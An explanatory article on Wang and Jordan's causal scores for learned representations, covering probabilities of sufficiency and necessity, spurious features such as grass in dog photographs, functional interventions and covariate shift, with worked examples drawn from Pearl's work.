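# Scoring learned representations by counterfactual label changes: non-spuriousness and efficiency

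## Why judge a representation by what would happen to the label?

In machine learning, a representation is a short list of numbers that a program computes from a much larger input, such as an image or a text. Its users hope that it keeps what matters in the input and will be useful for further tasks. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) proposed a causal test of whether it does. If a representation captures whether a photograph contains a dog's face, for example, the test is whether the photograph's label would have been different if a face that is there had been absent, or if one that is absent had been there.

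An image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, consists of 784 pixel values. A product review, stored as a count of each word in the vocabulary, may run to 5,000 numbers. A representation of such an input X = (X₁, …, Xₘ) is Z = f(X), where f is a fixed function and Z has far fewer dimensions than X. A feature is what one dimension of Z captures. Nobody has to name the features in advance, and many have no everyday name. The label, Y, is the category that human annotators give to the input. A common way to obtain a representation is to train a neural network to predict the labels and then keep the values in its top layer.

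Suppose the inputs are photographs labeled "dog" or "not dog". The dogs in this collection nearly always stand on grass, and photographs without dogs rarely show grass. A network could learn several features that predict the label well, including "grass", "dog face", and the combined feature "dog face and four legs".

### What accuracy leaves open

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which they set aside from the collection before training. Accuracy is the share of these examples on which the model's output matches the label. This check misses the problem in the dog example because grass appears with dogs in the held-out photographs just as it does in the rest. *Representation Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Wang, describes a network with high held-out accuracy whose outputs are badly wrong on photographs that show grass without dogs or dogs without grass. Training worked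 as intended, since the training objective rewards accuracy and grass predicts the label almost as well as the dog does. Grass is a spurious feature here, meaning that it appears with the label in the training data but would not cause the label if someone added it.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports an experiment on a similar case. It divided MNIST digits into two classes, low and high, and coloured each image red or green so that colour was more strongly correlated with the label than the digit's shape was. An ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data. Its accuracy fell to 17.1%, far worse than guessing, on test data in which the correlation between colour and label was reversed. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test data.

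Large models trained on broad data have the same weakness. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading cues from errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on ordinary questions about images. For instance, an open umbrella in a sunny scene can lead a model to answer that it is raining. For each cue, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. OpenAI's o3, one of 15 models tested, answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly but only 50.0% of the questions on generated images with the cue, where guessing would yield about 41%. These figures are weak evidence of how often such cues mislead models in everyday use, because Yang and colleagues kept only cues that had lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points. But they do show that a model can have a respectable overall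 score and still depend heavily on spurious features.

Neither high nor low accuracy shows whether a model relies on spurious features. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a model that correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird, from the water around it, and another case in which the model labels a jaguar "cheetah" even though it relies on the animal and not the background. Accuracy also does not measure redundancy. If every dog in the collection shows its face and all four legs, then "dog face" and "dog face and four legs" take the same value on every photograph and predict the label equally well.

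### Seeing a feature and forcing it

Working out what would happen to a label requires a description of how the data came about, usually a structural causal model. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables that the model explains; a function for each explained variable, which computes its value from other variables and the background; and a probability distribution over the background variables. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged.

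A dice game shows how observing a value differs from setting it. Let X be the sum of two dice and Y the difference between them. If a player sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so Y is certainly 0. But if someone announces "2" whatever the dice show, which is what do(X = 2) amounts to, the chance that Y is 0 remains one in six.

In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug seems beneficial when we observe who survives, but forcing everyone to take it would do harm. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Nearly all of these resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors give the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Among patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone had to take the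 drug, and 40% would if nobody took it. Taking the drug is a sign of resistance, much as grass is a sign in the dog photographs, and resistance accounts for the higher survival rate among those who took it.

One can also ask whether patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment can answer this, because nobody can go back and treat them, but the answer can be calculated from the full model. The calculation takes all the background conditions consistent with what happened (no drug, death), runs the functions again with the drug forced on, and adds up the probability of the conditions that now lead to survival. These make up 0.0105 of a total of 0.483, so about 2% of such patients would have lived. A statement about what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is known is called a counterfactual.

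The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in three levels. At the first, association, we observe how often photographs with grass have the label "dog". At the second, intervention, we consider how often photographs would have that label if we forced grass into all of them. At the third, the counterfactual, we consider whether a particular photograph of a street with no grass or dog would have had the label "dog" if it had contained grass. Wang and Jordan write Y(Z = z) for the counterfactual label, the label an example would have had if its feature had been forced to the value z.

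Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher one. Held-out accuracy is at the level of association, and a larger test set drawn in the same way doesn't change that. Predicting what would happen to the label if a feature were forced to take a different value therefore requires added assumptions about where the data came from.

### The assumed causal graph

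Wang and Jordan's assumptions fit into a small graph:

C → X₁, …, Xₘ → Y

Here C is an unobserved common cause that makes the parts of an input vary together. In an image, C may be the overall design, since a smooth design makes neighbouring pixels similar. Each pixel is a function of C and its own noise, and the label is a function of the pixels and further noise. In the dog example, we can think of C as including the habit of photographing dogs in parks, which puts grass and dogs in the same pictures.

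There is no arrow from C directly to Y. Wang and Jordan justify its absence on the grounds that annotators label each image by naming what they perceive in it. Annotators see only the pixels, so anything that affects the label must do so through them. If one could fix the entire image, seeing it and forcing it would therefore give the same label distribution, P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X). This equality may not hold for a single feature such as grass, because photographs with grass also differ from photographs without it in many other pixels, including those that show a dog.

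The representation Z has no node of its own in the graph because it is fully determined by the pixels. Forcing a feature on therefore means changing pixels, with C held fixed, until the feature is present.

The annotator assumption fails when the label was settled before the image existed, or independently of it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) describes a person who intends to write a 7 and then draws one. The intention is the label and causes the image, so the arrow runs from Y to X. It is debatable whether MNIST fits this description. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with an invented conversation in which one student repeats Schölkopf's view and another objects that in most such tasks the labels are human annotations of the pixels, which makes the image the cause. Suppose a carelessly drawn 7 looks like a 1. Lengthening the top stroke may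 change the label if it records what a reader sees, but no change to the pixels can alter a label that records what the writer meant. The same conversation mentions an X-ray image labeled with the result of a biopsy on the patient, and retouching that image would not change its label either.

ImageNet, a widely used collection of more than a million images in 1,000 classes, lies in between. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators typed the name of each class into search engines and used the search term as the label for every image retrieved. Annotators then saw the images with that one class name and selected those that contained an object of the class. They did not choose between labels or know what the other classes were, so their perception determined only which images entered the collection. When Tsipras and colleagues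 had 10,000 of the images annotated again, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and for 650 of these most annotators chose a main object that differed from the ImageNet label. The graph is therefore an approximation for a collection like this, and probably a poor one for crowded images.

The coloured digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* depart from the graph more clearly, because their label is a cause of their colour. The paper assigns each image a class based on its digit, switches the class at random in a quarter of cases, and then chooses the colour based on the resulting label. The departure matters for the evidence as well as the theory, since Wang and Jordan also test their method on coloured MNIST digits.

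### Adding and removing the three features

Given the graph, we can test a feature in two ways. Wang and Jordan call a feature non-spurious to the extent that adding it to a photograph with neither the feature nor the label would bring about the label. They call it efficient to the extent that removing it from a photograph with both would take the label away. "Efficient" here means free of redundancy and doesn't refer to the amount of computation.

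Grass scores badly on both counts. Adding a lawn beneath a parked car does not make an annotator see a dog, and a dog moved from a lawn to a beach is still a dog. Adding a dog face to a street scene does add the dog label, and in the simplified world of the example, erasing the face removes it. Adding the combined feature "dog face and four legs" also produces the label. But moving one leg out of the frame turns that feature off, and annotators would still see a dog. The combined feature is non-spurious but inefficient, because the legs contribute nothing once the face is there.

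In Wang and Jordan's approach, the verdict on "dog face" depends on the collection of images. One can remove a dog's face from a photograph by erasing the dog, which changes the label, or by turning its head away, which does not. If the photographs without a dog face mostly show dogs looking away, annotators will still label them "dog", so the face is not necessary for the label, but it is necessary if those photographs contain no dogs. Efficiency and non-spuriousness are therefore properties of a feature within a given population of images. Wang and Jordan point out that these counterfactuals may change when the mix of images changes, so a feature that scores well on one collection may not improve predictions on another.

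### Origin of the proposal

The two questions come from the law as much as from statistics. Under a common judicial standard, a plaintiff wins if the defendant's action more likely than not caused the damage. Pearl formally defined this probability in *Probabilities of causation* (*Synthese*, 1999), with separate quantities for an event that was necessary for another, sufficient for it, or both. Wang and Jordan replaced the defendant's action with a feature and the damage with the label. Their paper, posted as a preprint in September 2021 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in August 2024, also covers disentanglement, which requires different dimensions of a representation to capture features that do not causally affect one another. Wang and Jordan aimed to use a single dataset, whereas earlier causal methods, such as *Invariant Risk Minimization*, had mostly looked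 for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several datasets collected under different conditions.

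## How are non-spuriousness and efficiency defined, and how do they come apart?

The formal definitions in *Probabilities of causation* cover causes that either occur or do not. Wang and Jordan extend them to features with any number of values.

### The three probabilities

Consider an example whose representation has the value z and whose label is y. If the feature is a dog's face, z = 1 can stand for a photograph that shows one, and y = 1 for the label "dog". Non-spuriousness is the probability of sufficiency:

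PS = P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y)

P is a proportion in the population the examples come from. The vertical bar means "among examples where", so PS covers only examples with neither the feature nor the label. Y(Z = z) is the counterfactual label, the one an example would have if its feature were set to z. For the dog face, PS is the share of photographs with neither a dog face nor a dog label that would gain the label if a dog face were added.

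Efficiency is the probability of necessity:

PN = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y)

Here the calculation covers examples that have both the feature and the label, and PN is the share of them that would lose the label without the feature. The probability of necessity and sufficiency combines the two requirements:

PNS = P(Y(Z = z) = y, Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y)

The comma means "and". There is no conditioning bar, so PNS covers the whole population, whatever each example's actual feature and label. It is the share of examples that would have the label with the feature on and lack it with the feature off. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), which is about treatments and their outcomes, calls such cases "responders".

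PS is easy to confuse with P(Y = y | Z = z), the share of examples with the feature that have the label. If 95% of the photographs with grass have the label "dog", P(Y = y | Z = z) is 0.95. But PS for grass is close to zero, because it concerns photographs with neither grass nor the label "dog", and almost none of them would gain the label if someone added grass.

If a feature Z can only be 0 or 1, Z ≠ 1 means Z = 0. But if Z counts the legs visible in a photograph, forcing "not four" could mean any other number of legs. Wang and Jordan draw the new value at random, in proportion to how common each value is among examples with a count other than four.

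The definitions also apply to examples without the feature. A photograph with no dog face and no dog label has z = 0 and y = 0. Its PS is the probability that forcing the face off would remove the label from a photograph that has both, which is the PN for z = 1 and y = 1. Its PN is likewise the PS for z = 1 and y = 1. PNS is the same in both cases.

### How the three are related

Pearl proved an identity that links the three quantities:

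PNS = P(Z = z, Y = y) · PN + P(Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y) · PS

The proof relies only on consistency, the rule that forcing a feature to the value it already has leaves the label unchanged. The examples that count towards PNS fall into two groups, those with the feature and those without it.

- If an example has the feature, its actual label is Y(Z = z), which must be y. The example therefore has both feature and label, and would lose the label without the feature. The share of such examples is P(Z = z, Y = y) · PN.
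- If an example lacks the feature, its actual label is Y(Z ≠ z), which must differ from y. It therefore has neither feature nor label, and would gain the label with the feature. The share of such examples is P(Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y) · PS.

Adding the two shares gives the identity. For a feature with more than two values, the second step needs an extra assumption, because forcing "not four legs" may change a leg count of two to three and so change the label. The identity still holds if the feature's actual value is independent of how the label would respond to it.

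PNS cannot exceed the share of examples on which feature and label agree, because examples with only one of the two add nothing to it. PNS can therefore be low even when PN and PS are both 1. In one of Pearl's examples, players bet on a fair coin. A player who bet on heads and won would have lost by betting on tails, so PN is 1. A player who bet on tails and lost would have won by betting on heads, so PS is also 1. But PNS is only ½, because the coin shows tails in half of all tosses, and a bet on heads then loses.

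Pearl also describes a firing squad in which two perfect marksmen shoot if a court orders an execution, which it does with probability ½. If the prisoner is dead, the first marksman's shot was not necessary because the second would have killed him anyway, so PN is 0. If there was no order and the prisoner is alive, a shot from the first marksman would have been enough to kill him, so PS is 1. The identity gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½, the same PNS as for the bet. We therefore cannot tell from a middling PNS whether a feature is redundant, is spurious, or often disagrees with the label.

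### Sufficient without being necessary, and the reverse

PS and PN can each be high or low, in any combination. The table gives an example of each combination for the label "dog", assuming that photographs without a dog face contain no dogs.

| | Removing the feature takes the label away (high PN) | Removing the feature can leave the label (low PN) |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding the feature brings about the label (high PS)** | Dog face | Dog face and four legs |
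| **Adding the feature seldom brings about the label (low PS)** | Any animal | Grass |

The feature "any animal" is necessary for the label "dog" because a photograph with no animals has no dog. But an animal added to an empty street may be a horse or a pigeon, so the feature's PS is low and it is spurious under the formal definition. Unlike the presence of grass, though, being an animal is part of being a dog.

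Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, discusses the same combination using a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match. Each is necessary, since there would have been no fire without it, but they differ greatly in sufficiency. Where there is no fire, striking a match will nearly always start one because oxygen is nearly always present, so the match's PS is close to 1. Supplying oxygen will rarely start one, because somebody would have to be striking a match at the time. Pearl uses this difference to explain why people name the match as the cause. The example also shows that a feature's PS depends on how often the other things it needs are present.

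PN and PS can differ by a factor of thousands. *Probabilities of causation* adapts figures on children in southern Utah exposed to fallout from nuclear tests. Of 69,160 children with high exposure, 30 died of leukemia, compared with 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. Pearl assumed that high exposure never prevented a death from leukemia and that exposure was unrelated to other causes of the disease. On these assumptions, a child who died of leukemia after high exposure would have had a 37.5% chance of surviving without it (PN). A surviving child with low exposure would have had a chance of about 1.6 in 10,000 of dying if highly exposed (PS).

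Labeling errors affect the two scores differently. If the dog label always follows the dog face exactly, PN and PS are both 1. Suppose a software fault then deletes a random tenth of the dog labels. PN stays at 1, because it concerns only photographs that still have their label, and these would lose it without the face. PS falls to 0.9, because the fault would delete a tenth of the labels that adding a face would produce. If the fault instead adds the dog label to a random tenth of all photographs, PS stays at 1 and PN falls to 0.9. Pearl proved in general that random events that block the effect do not change PN, and that independent alternative causes of the effect do not change PS.

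### A simulated case worked by hand

Exact values of these scores require knowing how the label comes about, which is possible in a simulation. Wang and Jordan simulate a feature Z₁ that is on with probability 0.4. A label Y₁ equals Z₁ unless a noise bit, which is 1 with probability 0.2, flips it. This gives four kinds of example:

| Z₁ | Noise bit | Share of examples | Actual Y₁ | Y₁ with Z₁ forced on | Y₁ with Z₁ forced off |
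|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only examples in the first row have both the feature and the label. All of them would lose the label if the feature were turned off, so PN = 1. Only examples in the third row have neither, and all of them would gain the label if the feature were turned on, so PS = 1. The label responds in the required way only in these two rows, so PNS = 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.8. The identity also gives 0.32 · 1 + 0.48 · 1 = 0.8.

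These values depend on keeping each example's noise bit fixed. An example with both the feature and the label must have a noise bit of 0, and it keeps that bit when we switch the feature off. If we drew a new noise bit, the label would disappear in only 80% of cases. That figure is the average result of an intervention, whereas PN also uses what we can infer about each example's noise from its actual label. In real data the noise is hidden, and even in this simulation Wang and Jordan plot lower bounds on the scores, not the exact values.

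Wang and Jordan also simulate a second feature, Z₂, which is a copy of Z₁ flipped with probability p. When p is small, Z₂ predicts Y₁ well. But Z₂ does not appear in the rule for Y₁, so forcing Z₂ while leaving Z₁ alone never changes the label, and PS, PN and PNS are all exactly 0. They nevertheless report that the unconditional scores of Z₂ for Y₁ rise as p falls, which they attribute to Z₂ becoming a better surrogate for Z₁. But a surrogate can score above 0 only if forcing it also changes the feature it stands for.

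A second simulated label makes the same issue clearer. Y₂ is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, again with a 20% chance of a flip. Let p = 0.1, and take an example in which Z₁ and Y₂ are both 0, so the noise bit must be 0. Suppose we force Z₁ on. If we let Z₂ follow it, as the simulation's equations imply, Z₂ will be on in 90% of cases, and PS is 0.9. If we leave Z₂ where it was, it will be on in only 10% of cases, and PS is 0.1. As Z₂ becomes a closer copy of Z₁, the first value rises towards 1, the second falls towards 0, and Wang and Jordan's scores rise.

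Pearl's example of a match and oxygen can work like the second calculation. Suppose each is present half the time and they are always present or absent together. Striking a match at random moments would start a fire half the time. But whenever there is no match and no fire, there is also no oxygen, so striking a match in those cases would never start a fire, and the match's PS is 0. A feature's score therefore depends on which other features change when we force that feature to change.

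### Scoring a dataset and a single dimension

The definitions so far give a score for one pair of values, z and y. For a dataset of n examples, Wang and Jordan multiply the scores:

PNSₙ(Z, Y) = ∏ᵢ P(Y(Z = zᵢ) = yᵢ, Y(Z ≠ zᵢ) ≠ yᵢ)

zᵢ and yᵢ are the representation and label of example i, and ∏ means the product over all examples. Two examples with the same representation and label contribute the same factor, since each factor is a proportion of the population. In the simulation, an example contributes 0.8 if its label matches Z₁ and 0.2 if it doesn't, because the label differs from Z₁ only when the noise bit is 1. Ten examples, two of them with flipped labels, would score 0.8⁸ · 0.2², or about 0.0067.

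The product shrinks as the dataset grows, so it is useful only for comparing representations on the same examples. A low score on one example also lowers the whole product, and a score of 0 makes it 0, however well the representation does on the rest.

A representation can score well as a whole even if some of its dimensions add nothing. Wang and Jordan give the example of an input with three parts, X₁, X₂ and X₃, where the label is X₁ plus some noise. The first dimension of the representation is X₁ itself, and the second is X₁ with a little noise added. Together they have a high PNS because they contain what determines the label and only a negligible amount of useless information, but the second dimension adds nothing to the first. By the same reasoning, a representation made up of one good feature and 19 near copies of it could also score well.

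Wang and Jordan therefore define a conditional PNS, which scores one dimension while the others stay fixed. Write Zⱼ for the dimension in question and Z₋ⱼ for all the others:

PNS(Zⱼ, Y | Z₋ⱼ) = P(Y(Zⱼ = zⱼ, Z₋ⱼ = z₋ⱼ) = y, Y(Zⱼ ≠ zⱼ, Z₋ⱼ = z₋ⱼ) ≠ y)

Both counterfactual labels come from setting the other dimensions to their values in the example and varying only Zⱼ. With X₁ fixed, changing its noisy copy doesn't change the label, so the copy's conditional score is low. The dataset version is again the product of the scores of all examples.

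In the binary simulation, the exact conditional PNS for Y₁ is 0.8 for Z₁ and 0 for Z₂, for every value of p. The conditional PNS also resolves an apparent contradiction in the paper, which describes each feature as insufficient for Y₂ and later calls both non-spurious for it. Z₁ alone is insufficient because Y₂ also requires Z₂. If we hold Z₂ on, switching Z₁ on produces the label in every example with a noise bit of 0, and the conditional PNS is 0.8. If we hold Z₂ off, Z₁ has no effect and the score is 0. Wang's slides give the conditional score with all the other features held on, which suits labels that require several features at once.

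### When either of two features is enough

Holding the other features on gives the worst result when each feature can produce the label alone. Suppose that Y = 1 whenever Z₁ or Z₂ is on, with no noise, and that both are on. Turning off either one leaves the label unchanged because the other is still on. Each feature therefore has a conditional PNS of 0, the same score as a feature with no connection to the label, even though turning off both would change Y to 0.

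The dataset version makes this worse because it multiplies the scores across examples. Z₁ scores 0 on every example in which Z₂ is on, even if Z₁ is off, so one such example makes the whole product for Z₁ 0. The same is true of Z₂ when Z₁ is on. Noise in the labels does not help, because changing one feature while the other is on still would not affect the label.

The unconditional score may do better, but how much better depends on what "not z" means for a pair of features. Wang and Jordan describe it as changing every dimension, which turns both features off and gives a PNS of 1. But their formula draws from all values of Z other than the observed one. If the two features are independent and each is on half the time, the three alternatives to "both on" are equally likely. Only "both off" removes the label, so PNS is ⅓.

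Philosophers and lawyers know this problem as overdetermination. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, whose stones hit a window at the same moment. Either stone alone would have broken it. Common-law courts often ask whether the damage would have happened "but for" the act. By that test neither child broke the window, although most people would say that both did. A definition by Joseph Halpern and Pearl avoids this result by testing Suzy's throw as if Billy had not thrown. It allows this change because Suzy's stone would still break the window.

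The same repair would work for features. With Z₂ held off, Z₁ fully determines the label, and vice versa, so each would score 1. But someone would have to decide which features to hold off. For a representation with 20 on-off features, testing one feature means choosing among 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) sets of the others to hold off. The definition also gives odd answers in some cases. In another of Hitchcock's stories, Suzy throws a stone, Billy blocks it, and the window stays whole. If the model includes the stone's flight as a separate variable, the definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the window staying whole. Hitchcock writes that no later definition matches people's judgments in every case either.

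### What a redundant feature is worth

Whether a score of 0 is a mistake depends on what the representation is for. Dropping one of two interchangeable features is right if the aim is the shortest summary of one collection, but the second feature may be a useful backup if the representation must also work on other photographs.

Suppose annotators write "dog" when they see a dog's face or tail. A collection has 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 without dogs. Of the dog photographs, 900 show both the face and the tail, 50 show only the face, and 50 show only the tail. In a representation with one dimension for the face and one for the tail, both dimensions have a conditional dataset score of 0.

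If we drop the tail from the representation, it is no longer held fixed, and we can imagine removing the face by substituting a random photograph without one. Of the 1,050 such photographs, 1,000 show no dog, so the face's PN is about 0.95, and its PS is 1. A program that predicts "dog" from the face alone is right on 1,950 of the 2,000 photographs. But if 300 of the next 1,000 dogs have their backs to the camera, with only the tail visible, the program will miss all 300. The high scores on the first collection did not reflect this weakness because few of its dogs had hidden faces.

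A single dimension can keep both cues without redundancy by capturing "face or tail", since a feature need not correspond to one visible part. Adding this combined feature always brings about the label and removing it always takes the label away, so PS and PN are both 1. The feature also stays on when one part is hidden. The conditional score therefore penalises storing the two cues in separate dimensions, but it does not penalise using both. This solution requires a representation that can combine inputs in the right way. A neural network can do this, but Wang and Jordan also consider representations in which each dimension selects a single part of the input, such as one word count, and cannot express "this word or that one".

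### Sufficient causes and sufficient statistics

In statistics, "sufficient" usually has another meaning. A summary of an input is a sufficient statistic for the label if, given the summary, the rest of the input provides no more information about the label. This property concerns association, and a feature can have it without being causally sufficient, or be causally sufficient without having it. In a collection where every dog stands on grass and no other photograph contains grass, grass is a sufficient statistic for the label, although it is a spurious feature. In the collection with faces and tails, the dog face has a PS of 1 but is not a sufficient statistic, because the tail still helps identify which photographs without a face have the label.

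The two ideas coincide in one special case, when the label has two values. Wang and Jordan note that E[Y | X], the probability of the label given the entire input, is then the minimal sufficient statistic, the most compact summary that loses nothing about the label, and that it would also be the best necessary and sufficient representation. But using it would require knowing this probability for every possible image, and a collection in which all the dogs stand on grass cannot provide it for a dog on a beach.

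## What does it mean to force a feature on or off in an image?

A feature is computed from the pixels, so changing the feature requires changing the pixels, usually in any of many possible ways. Wang and Jordan mention a feature that is on when the product of two pixel values is below 0.01. Darkening either pixel or both turns it on, but the resulting images differ. There are far more ways to remove a dog's face. Erasing the dog and turning its head away both work, but only erasing the dog changes the label. We therefore have to specify how the face is removed before we can say what the label would be without it.

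### When the way of changing a feature matters

Medicine has the same problem. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who study total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one component is high and the other low, but the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. Their figures imply a population rate of about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could raise or lower the risk.

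A researcher asked what medium cholesterol does could report both values, average them using a prior probability for each way of reaching "medium", or decline to answer. The researcher could also report just one value, which Spirtes and Scheines call misleading. They point out that a randomised trial would lead to this misleading report, because the researcher could not tell from the trial that the result depended on how the treatment changed cholesterol.

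The ambiguity is harmless if every way of making the change has the same effect. Some researchers construct features so that this is true. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines the visual cause of a behaviour as a variable built from smaller ones such as pixels, and *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states together only if they have the same effect. For the label "dog", such a grouping would put dogs seen from behind with dogs seen from the front, so "visible dog" would qualify as a feature but "dog face" would not. But this requires knowing how annotators would label every possible image. Wang and Jordan want to score any feature that a network might learn, so they average over the ways of changing it.

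### Why the feature is not a variable in the graph

Adding Z to the causal graph and forcing it like any other variable does not work. If Z comes after the pixels, forcing it changes only the number that records whether there is a face and leaves the photograph as it was. Annotators would see the same pixels and give the same label, so every feature would score 0. Z cannot come before the pixels as their cause either, because forcing an effect does not change its cause, and changing the pixels directly can change Z.

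Wang and Jordan also argue that variables in a structural causal model must be related by functions with random disturbances, and Z has none. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, describe a problem that arises with or without random disturbances. A standard model lets us intervene on any set of variables at once, so if LDL, HDL and total cholesterol were separate variables, we could set all three to values that don't add up. Similarly, we could set the pixels to show a dog's face and set Z to "no face". Beckers and colleagues add constraints to causal models to rule out such combinations. Wang and Jordan keep the standard model and treat forcing a feature as a change to the pixels.

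### Redrawing the image

The method they use, called a functional intervention, comes from *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021). One of that paper's examples is a patient who receives several doses of a drug. An ordinary intervention would set each dose, whereas a functional intervention sets only the total dose. The individual doses are then drawn at random from the combinations that add up to this total, with the confounder, a common cause of the doses and the outcome, held fixed.

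For images, the procedure has four steps. Suppose we want to know how often photographs would be labeled "dog" if they all had a dog's face.

1. Take a photograph and hold its common cause C, its overall design, fixed.
2. Consider all the images that this C could produce, discard those without a dog's face, and draw one of the rest at random, giving likelier images a higher chance.
3. Find the label that annotators would give to the new image.
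4. Repeat this for the whole population and average the results.

As a formula, this is:

P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = ∫ P(C) · [ ∫ P(X | f(X) = z, C) · P(Y | X) dX ] dC

P(C) is how common each design is, the middle factor is the distribution the new image is drawn from, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of its label. C does not appear in P(Y | X) because annotators see only the pixels. Statisticians call this a soft intervention because it gives the pixels a new distribution instead of one fixed value.

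The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | f(X) = z) has almost the same formula, but with P(C | f(X) = z) in place of P(C). This is the difference between seeing a feature and forcing it. Suppose half of all photographs come from parks and half from streets, and that grass and dogs are unrelated within each setting. Dogs appear in 80% of the park photographs and 10% of the street photographs, and grass appears in 90% and 10% respectively. Then 73% of photographs with grass have the label "dog", compared with 17% of those without, because most photographs with grass come from parks. If we force grass on, the mix of parks and streets stays the same, and the share with the label is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 45%. Forcing grass off also gives 45%, so grass has no effect on the label.

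This result depends on C accounting for everything that links grass to dogs. If dogs in the parks stay on the lawns and people stay on the paths, then park images drawn with grass will contain dogs more often than those drawn without it, and grass will seem to cause the label. The assumed graph rules this out by making the pixels independent of one another once C is known.

The formula becomes simpler when f merely copies some of the pixels, because there is only one way to force these to given values. The other pixels follow their usual distribution for each C. If S is the set of copied pixels, then:

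P(Y | do(X_S = z)) = ∫ P(Y | X_S = z, C) · P(C) dC

This is back-door adjustment, a standard way to remove the influence of a common cause. It compares examples that have the same C and then averages over the population, as the calculation with parks and streets did. If f copies the entire image, C drops out and the result is P(Y | X = z).

Redrawing an image can change much more than editing it, because the new image shares the old one's design but may differ in any detail that C leaves open. Taken literally, the procedure also redraws an image that already has the desired feature value, which could change its label. That would break consistency, which the identity linking PNS to PN and PS relies on. We can avoid this by redrawing only images that have the wrong value. The resulting images still follow the required distribution, so this approach fits Wang and Jordan's definition, and the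 example below uses it.

Puli and colleagues require every value of the feature to be possible at every value of the confounder, a condition they call functional positivity. If some designs, such as underwater scenes, never include a dog's face, then forcing a face on is undefined for those designs because there is no such image to draw.

### The same feature in two collections

The new images come from the population, so a feature's score depends on which images the population contains. Suppose we have two collections of 1,000 photographs, all with the same C, and annotators write "dog" whenever they see any part of a dog.

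| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs facing the camera | 500 | 500 |
| Dogs looking away | 25 | 450 |
| No dog | 475 | 50 |
| PN of "dog face" | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| PS of "dog face" | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy when predicting "dog" from the face alone | 97.5% | 55% |

To calculate PN, we take a photograph with a dog's face and replace it with a random photograph from the same collection that has no dog's face. In collection A, 475 of the 500 photographs without a dog's face show no dog, so the label disappears in 95% of cases. In collection B, only 50 of the 500 show no dog, so the label disappears in 10%. PS is 1 in both collections because every photograph with a dog's face has the label.

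Annotators follow the same rule in both collections, which differ only in what the faceless photographs show. But a developer who chose "dog face" for its high scores on collection A would find that a program using it was right only 55% of the time on collection B.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the labeling rule stays the same. Wang and Jordan warn that a high score may not carry over to such cases, in a passage that appears in the journal version but not in their February 2022 preprint. In the introductions to both versions, they claim more optimistically that sufficiency "ensures" that a representation will probably remain informative on a new dataset. The added passage does not support this claim without a further condition.

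### What would have to stay the same

The condition is that the following distribution does not change:

∫ P(X | f(X) = z, C) · P(C) dC

This is the distribution of images that results from forcing the feature to z. In collection A, PN depends on the 5% of faceless photographs that show a dog, and the number of faces can change without affecting it. For example, a new collection with 900 dog faces, 5 dogs looking away and 95 photographs without dogs would still give a PN of 0.95, and predicting from the face alone would be right 99.5% of the time.

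If the distributions with the feature forced on and forced off both stay the same, a high score limits the errors on new data. Let a be the probability of the label "dog" with a face forced on, and b the probability with it forced off. A program that predicts "dog" exactly when it detects a face will be wrong on at most (1 − a) + b of the new photographs, provided that it detects faces perfectly and the labeling rule is unchanged. The first term is the share of errors if every photograph had a face, and the second is the share if none did. The photographs that actually have faces cannot contribute more errors than the first term, and those without faces cannot contribute more than the second. For collection A, a is 1 and b is 0.05, so the error rate cannot exceed 5%. In collection B, b is 0.9, so the limit calculated from collection A no longer applies.

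A developer cannot tell from collection A whether the condition will hold elsewhere, because its photographs do not show how often dogs look away in other collections. With methods that use several datasets, such as *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the developer can at least check whether a relation has changed between those datasets.

### Do ordinary interventions have the same problem?

Wang and Jordan reply that ordinary interventions on part of an input also depend on the population. If we force a single pixel X₁ to the value x₁, the result is:

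P(Y | do(X₁ = x₁)) = ∫ P(Y | X₁ = x₁, X₂, …, Xₘ) · P(X₂, …, Xₘ) dX₂ … dXₘ

This average depends on the values that the other pixels usually take. Similarly, if the outcome of a medical treatment varies with age, the average outcome depends on how old the patients are.

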